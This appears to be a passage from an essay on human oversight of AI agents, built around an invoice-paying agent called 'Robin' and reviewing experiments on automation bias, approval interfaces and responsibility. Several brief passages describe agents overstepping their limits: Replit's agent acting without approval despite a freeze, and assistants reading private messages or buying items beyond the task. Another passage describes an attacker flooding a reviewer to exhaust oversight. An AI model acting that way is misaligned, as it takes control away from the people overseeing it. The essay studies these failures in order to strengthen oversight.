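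California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves in a lawsuit by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't make them automatically liable. They can still dispute what caused the harm or whether anyone could have foreseen it, and present evidence that other people were at fault.

A software company in California could not blame Robin for a false payment, but it could argue that its customer's finance manager should have noticed the account number. The approval log would support that argument because it records the manager's name and the time of the click.

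### The nearest human

That manager could become what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and blaming the operator similarly protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only whether the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators took the light to mean the valve was shut. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on them. Another example is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot suddenly handed control to pilots who could not make sense of their instruments.

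An approval step can put an office worker in a similar position, especially as observers place more blame on people who could have overridden the machine. But not every blamed approver is in a moral crumple zone. A manager who approves ten payments a day, with full access to supplier records and a quiet office, has real control, and it is fair to hold them responsible for a payment they didn't look at. Elish based the idea on detailed histories of particular accidents, which can't show how common the pattern is among people who approve AI agents' actions.

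### Setting the rules before the agent acts

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that reviewing an agent's actions one at a time defeats the purpose of having an agent, while reviewing only the overall pattern comes too late to prevent some harm. They propose that people do more of their oversight beforehand.

Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. The leader writes down what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, what it should consider, and when it must stop and ask. Afterwards the leader reads the records and revises these instructions. Over a week, the agent might have a good reason for each meeting it turns down, but mostly turn down students who need supervision. A leader who approved each refusal separately might never notice this pattern.

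On this account, the leader who sets the rules must answer for any harm that their role required them to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only if they had a chance to respond to the reasons against what they did, which seems to exclude harm that nobody could have foreseen. Baum and colleagues reply that the leader had that chance earlier, when deciding what precautions to take. A leader who has to answer for harm does not necessarily deserve blame, since they may have a good justification or excuse.

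Baum and colleagues add that responsibility is "not a pie". If the agent broke a sensible rule, the company that supplied the agent can also be fully responsible, without making the leader any less responsible. Experiments that ask people to divide 100 points of blame can't capture this, because points given to one party are unavailable to the others. Lemkin's freeze was a sensible rule, so on this view Replit is answerable for the agent's failure to follow it.

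The argument also suggests that the wrong person may be answering for the invoices. A manager who only clicks "approve" may have had no say in what the software can do or how many payments arrive. The director who decided that 67 minutes was enough for 200 payments had more opportunity to prevent the harm.

Baum and colleagues consider their approach compatible with Article 14, which requires oversight to suit a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. They acknowledge that written rules and regular inspections can end up being done for show. Inspection also takes time and attention, and only 20% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues kept logs of their agents' actions or audited them. Baum and colleagues address who ought to answer for an agent, but they offer no evidence that people who write an agent's rules feel more responsible or catch more errors.

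### When an approval is a weak safeguard

Legal accountability depends on contracts, roles and records, not on the approver's feelings. If the firm pays a fraudster, it normally still owes the real supplier, whether the manager feels guilty or sees the payment as Robin's doing. The manager may feel terrible about a mistake for which only the firm is liable, or lose their job over one they feel nothing about.

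Closing this gap would not necessarily make anyone safer. Telling the manager that they are accountable could help if they have been approving payments without checking them, despite having time to. If they have 20 seconds for a check that takes three minutes, it would mainly make them more anxious, or teach them to keep a record of their complaints.

An approval also does little when the approver sees only the agent's own summary, however long they spend on it, or when the harm is spread over many actions. If a fraudster takes $200 a week through one supplier's account, each payment looks ordinary to the manager. Requiring approval offers no protection if the agent can act without it, as Replit's agent did.

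Approvals are more useful when they are few and each one matters, and when the approver has independent information, enough time and permission to say no. Even then, an organisation needs to know how many errors its approvers catch. Anthropic's testers caught about one in seven, so a risk assessment that assumed people like them catch every error would be badly wrong.

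## Which changes to interfaces and working rules keep overseers responsible

A change to the invoice screen could make the finance manager feel more responsible without helping the manager spot a false account number. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people programmed with an AI agent, and it distinguishes three kinds of oversight. "Perceived oversight" is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the agent's work. "Behavioral oversight" is the checking that others can observe, such as opening the code or running more tests. Oversight is "effective" only if the person finds a planted defect and deals with it. Researchers have rarely tested a remedy on all three, and they have seldom also varied how human the machine seemed.

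### Leaving the overseer a real choice

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to oversee a delivery drone in ten simulated flights, each a 40-second video. Near the end of each flight, a signal warned of trouble, such as strong wind or a broken camera. The participant then had up to seven seconds to pick an action, such as flying higher or landing immediately. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out those it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants could select all six, four, two or only one. In the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available.

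In the tenth flight, every action ended in a crash. Participants then rated the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. People with one action felt less responsible than people in any other group. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and understood less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between people with two, four and six actions, so two were enough to prevent this drop.

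It is less clear whether people with one action shifted responsibility to the AI. The researchers report in their abstract that judgments of the AI's responsibility did not change, but their results include a significant difference in these judgments between the group with one action and the group with six.

People who could select only one action also decided faster and were right more often. They were bound to be more accurate, because that action was always the right one. A real system would sometimes grey out the right action. If people with two actions always had the right one available and picked it 80% of the time, giving them a choice would save more drones only if the AI's single choice were wrong more than 20% of the time.

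Faas and colleagues see a dilemma in restricting what overseers can do. Restrictions may make the drone safer, but they can also remove the responsibility that was a reason for having a human there. In their experiment, accuracy improved significantly only when people had no choice left. They ask whether the law should require human oversight where the human adds so little.

They also warn that designers may be tempted to offer "pseudo-choices", which look like control but can't prevent harm. For example, participants could refuse every action, but refusing couldn't save the drone, and they refused in fewer than 2% of decisions.

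Nobody had a meaningful choice in the tenth flight, yet people with six actions felt more responsible for the crash than people with one. This conflicts with the researchers' conclusion that people felt responsible only when they had a meaningful choice. The people with six actions had faced real choices in the earlier flights and had no way of knowing that the tenth was different. A company could therefore raise its staff's ratings of responsibility by adding controls that have no useful effect.

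An earlier report on the same experiment, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), found that people who had only one action available felt less autonomous and considered the work less meaningful than people who had a choice. Both differences grew over the session, which typically lasted 40 minutes. Among people who had a choice, each extra point of perceived autonomy was associated with about five percentage points higher accuracy, although doing well may also make people feel more autonomous.

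A manager whose screen has only an "approve" button is in much the same position as the people who had only one action available. Adding "hold" and "ask the supplier" buttons would help, but only if holding a payment really stops it and the director doesn't complain about every delay.

### Making people answerable

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft and responded to events on its instruments. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events. The aid failed to announce six of 100 events, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although they knew the instruments were always accurate.

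These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. Telling overseers that a machine is imperfect may therefore not be enough to make them look at the instruments. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it handled about 89 events correctly and those without it about 84.

In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports that this bias fell in flight simulations when people were responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Mosier and colleagues found airline pilots harder to influence, perhaps because pilots already expect to answer for a flight.

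Kupfer and colleagues then tried a similar remedy in hiring. They asked 93 people, mostly students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs, using a dashboard that rated the applicants. For each job, the dashboard overrated two applicants and underrated a third because it didn't recognise an academic title. People could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' detailed pages.

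One group received basic instructions. A second group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check the ratings. A third read that data protection law required them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning.

People in the third group agreed more strongly than those given basic instructions that they had checked the dashboard because they felt responsible (3.50 against 2.64 out of 5). But they checked no more than the basic-instructions group, as measured by their logged clicks, page visits and time. People who had read about errors did check more. More time and activity on the detailed pages correlated with better choices of applicants (correlations between 0.28 and 0.49).

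In the earlier model of the decision to check, the message about responsibility was meant to raise *s*, the share of a loss that people expect to answer for, while the warning raised *p*, their estimate of the chance of an error. Only the warning increased checking. But each group had about 30 people, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect of the message about responsibility. The warning also came just before a short task, and it might have less effect on a manager who has seen it every morning for a year.

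In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a simulation game with an automated partner. Half expected to be interviewed about their decisions afterwards, and the other half read that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed on three of 11 measures (the resources they shared and both players' scores), but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. The comparison is hard to interpret because people may put less effort into a game if they think nobody is recording it.

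Adding a second approver may not help either. Kupfer and colleagues describe a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when they were taught about automation bias and encouraged to verify the system than when they were only prompted to verify it.

Organisations are often advised to name a human owner for each AI agent. Microsoft describes a software setting that supports this by sending an agent's requests for confirmation to a particular person. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) recommends assigning oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene. If an owner lacks these, naming them may do little more than determine who is blamed when something goes wrong.

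A firm could test whether naming an owner improves oversight by randomly assigning some payment queues to a named manager and others to "Finance team". It would plant the same false invoices in both sets of queues and give reviewers equal time and access to records. If the named managers caught no more of the false invoices, the firm might still want to name an owner so that others knew whom to call, but it would have no reason to count doing so as a safety measure.

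### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means interrupting a quick decision so that the person has to think. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* gives the example of doctors, who sometimes have to consider another diagnosis before they accept the first one. When people work with AI, a designer can hold back the machine's answer until the user has given their own, or make the user wait before seeing it.

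Buçinca and colleagues compared cognitive forcing with simple explanations of an AI's recommendations in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Forcing significantly reduced overreliance, but people trusted and liked the systems less when they performed better with them. Forcing mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy thinking hard. A manager who already finds invoices tedious may be the least likely to benefit, and could learn to type anything just to dismiss the box.

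*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* tested whether the order in which people see evidence matters. An AI system gave 150 people in Spain wrong assessments of whether defendants were guilty. People judged less accurately if they saw the AI's assessment before making their own judgment. This is a reason for the manager to look up the supplier's account before reading Robin's note.

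Interfaces should not make it harder to reject a machine's output than to accept it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra work. If a manager can approve an invoice with one click but has to fill in a form to reject it, the design encourages approving incorrect invoices. Making rejection easier adds no work for the manager, while a forced pause adds time to every invoice, including the correct ones.

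An extra 15 seconds on each of 200 payments would take 50 minutes a day, and the manager has only 67 minutes for the whole queue. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which applies forced thinking to plans that an AI proposes for writing tasks, also notes that too much disruption can increase mental effort and worsen performance. Forced thinking is therefore more practical for the few payments that look unusual.

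### Changing what the machine writes

Designers can also remove humanlike wording. In *Dehumanizing Machines* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues asked people to edit AI-written text to make it less humanlike, and used the edits to build a list of possible changes. In *HumT DumT* (2025), Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky measured how humanlike a language model's text sounded and developed a way to make it less so while preserving the model's performance. They also found that users preferred less humanlike answers in many contexts, so plainer text may be less unpopular than designers fear. But this preference doesn't show that users check the answers more carefully, and neither paper tests whether less humanlike text helps overseers catch more errors.

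Some humanlike wording can help. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with access to answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less and answered more questions correctly, seemingly because they followed fewer of its wrong answers, although they still followed some. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

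Banning the word "I" would therefore remove a potentially useful warning, "I'm not sure about this account", along with "I'm happy with this one". The two phrases are equally humanlike, but the first encourages the manager to look at the invoice and the second suggests there is no need. Like the rising pitch in the submarine experiment, the warning would help only if it appeared mainly beside doubtful accounts.

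A notice that Robin is software might do less than designers hope. Freire and colleagues argue that people can know they are dealing with a computer and still respond as if it had a humanlike mind. They use the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people set its aims and limits. The term avoids calling Robin an employee without suggesting that it acts only on command, as a calculator does. But it may not lead managers to check Robin's work more carefully.

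### What humanlike design can offer an overseer

The best argument for giving Robin some character comes from people who tried this kind of work. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops with four groups of three people who had experience marking student work in psychology or computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, and then designed a better interface on paper.

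Many participants disliked checking the AI's marks. Some felt bored, tired or useless, and others felt stressed. Two of the four groups added a character to their design. One drew a chatbot with a human name and appearance, and the other drew a penguin that danced or smiled when a student gave a good answer. Participants thought an AI they could talk to as a colleague would make the work more enjoyable, help them understand its marks and let them share responsibility with it. One person had already felt less lonely and more secure while checking because responsibility seemed shared.

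Boredom can make people check less carefully, and a pleasant interface may keep them careful for longer. Conversational interfaces are also useful, since a manager who can type "Why is this account different from last month's?" may find the answer faster than one who has to search three menus. People may accept a new system more readily if it is easy to talk to.

But some participants wanted to share responsibility with the AI, which is what critics of humanlike design worry about. Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI could increase bias even as it helps overseers feel connected. They did not test whether people caught more wrong marks with the chatbot or the penguin.

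Many of these benefits don't depend on a face or a job title. For example, the manager could ask a plain "Invoice tool" questions in ordinary English. Workshop participants also wanted contact with other people. One group designed a "Board of Shame" where markers could share strange or funny student answers. A weekly conversation between two finance managers about the oddest invoices would meet the same need, and might also teach them about fraud.

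### Asking for approval at better moments

Most workshop participants began by marking every answer again, even though their job was to oversee the AI's marks. They found this slow and frustrating. Two groups then left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each mark, and one of them also separated finding errors from correcting them. All four groups wanted to sort the answers so they could start with the important ones, such as those of students who had narrowly failed. Several wanted to see how certain the AI was about its marks.

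These participants no longer decided on each mark, but in exchange they could choose which marks to check. The approach depends on sorting the answers well, since an overseer who checks only borderline marks will miss a serious mistake elsewhere.

People can oversee software agents in more ways, because they can approve a plan, a single step or the result. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared four arrangements with 48 people who supervised agents on live websites. Agents took fewer problematic actions when people supervised them through plans, but planning did less to help people stop a problematic action once it was visible. The researchers conclude that people also need to recognise risky moments as they arise. For example, a manager might approve a sensible plan for paying suppliers and later miss an altered account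 number in one of the payments.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make such decisions, one interviewee often approved requests without much thought because they were "in a rush to deliver something". The study also cites research in which users preferred to confirm intermediate steps rather than only the final result, since an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. However, asking users to confirm more steps also gives them more opportunities to approve something in a hurry.

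People could avoid many of these requests by setting rules in advance, as Baum and colleagues recommend. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a simple version of this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

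One group approved or denied every action. An AI model allowed some actions for a second group and referred the rest to them. People in the third group wrote their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Arrangement | Average requests for approval | Overreaching actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
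| Person decides on every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| AI model refers doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 54% |
| Person sets rules first | 10.9 | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest overreaching actions. After statistical adjustment, their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided on everything (95% interval 8 to 32 points). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they saw. The "never" rules stopped every overreaching action they covered, but people chose "never" only 16 times.

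Writing the rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk. The groups may also have differed from the start, because Yan recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. People in all three groups reported similarly high control, so a firm that judged these arrangements by asking users how much control they felt would have missed the difference in protection.

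Requests for approval also use up a reviewer's limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring too many actions to a tired reviewer can make a system less safe, and that an attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests. In the invoice case, a fraudster might send 50 harmless but odd-looking invoices on a Friday afternoon and hide the false one among them. Limiting requests would protect the manager's attention, but the software would then need a safe way to handle the overflow, such as holding those payments until Monday.

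### The invoice screen, redesigned

In the redesigned version, the software compares each supplier's account number with the one the firm last paid. It holds any payment to a new or changed account until someone has called the supplier on a number already on file. The manager reviews about 20 unusual payments a day, and the other 180 go out under rules the director has signed.

For each unusual payment, the manager looks up the supplier's record before the screen shows the software's assessment. The manager can then approve, hold or question the payment with one click. Robin's portrait and job title are gone, but the manager can still ask the software questions in ordinary English.

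The ratings below show how well experiments support each change. "Tested" means researchers measured the change's effect on checking or on acceptance of wrong answers, though in a different kind of work. "Partly tested" means they measured something related or tested only part of the change. "Untested" means only advice or argument supports the change.

| Change | Main support | Rating |
|---|---|---|
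| Hold every payment to a changed account | "Never" rules in the experiment by Yan | Partly tested |
| Review 20 unusual payments instead of all 200 | Workshop designs and arguments about limited attention | Untested |
| Offer "approve", "hold" and "question" | Felt responsibility in the drone experiment | Partly tested |
| Look up the record before seeing the software's assessment | Experiments on cognitive forcing and the order of evidence | Tested |
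| Tell the manager what errors the software makes | Hiring experiment by Kupfer and colleagues | Tested |
| Name one manager as the owner | Common advice | Untested |
| Remove the portrait and job title | Mixed results from experiments on humanlike cues | Partly tested |
| Show "I'm not sure about this account" only beside doubtful accounts | Experiment by Kim and colleagues | Tested |
| Plant a few false invoices each month and count those caught | Advice to measure how well oversight works | Untested |

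The last change follows a recommendation from Mitchell and colleagues that organisations measure and monitor the quality of oversight. The tests would also show whether the other changes were working. The firm would have to make sure that no planted invoice could lead to a real payment. It would also have to tell managers that it runs such tests, because a manager who discovered one without warning might reasonably feel tricked.

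In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, a manager who spends an hour a day glancing at every payment catches four of the 40 false ones each month. In the same hour, the manager could fully check 20 payments, at three minutes each, and catch six in ten of the false ones among them. If 30 of the month's 40 false payments were among those chosen for full checks, the manager would catch 18.

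The result depends on how the software chooses payments for the pile. If it picked 20 a day at random, only about four false ones a month would reach the manager, who would catch two or three, fewer than by glancing at everything. The new arrangement is better only if at least seven of the 40 false payments reach the pile. The three minutes also allow for only an occasional phone call, so the manager would need help in a month when many suppliers changed banks.

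*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends asking for confirmation when the next step is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the system's usual scope. A payment to a changed account meets at least one of these conditions, and the software can detect the change by comparing the account with last month's records. If the software instead asked for confirmation only when Robin's confidence was low, an invoice that Robin wrongly accepted could be paid without the manager seeing it.
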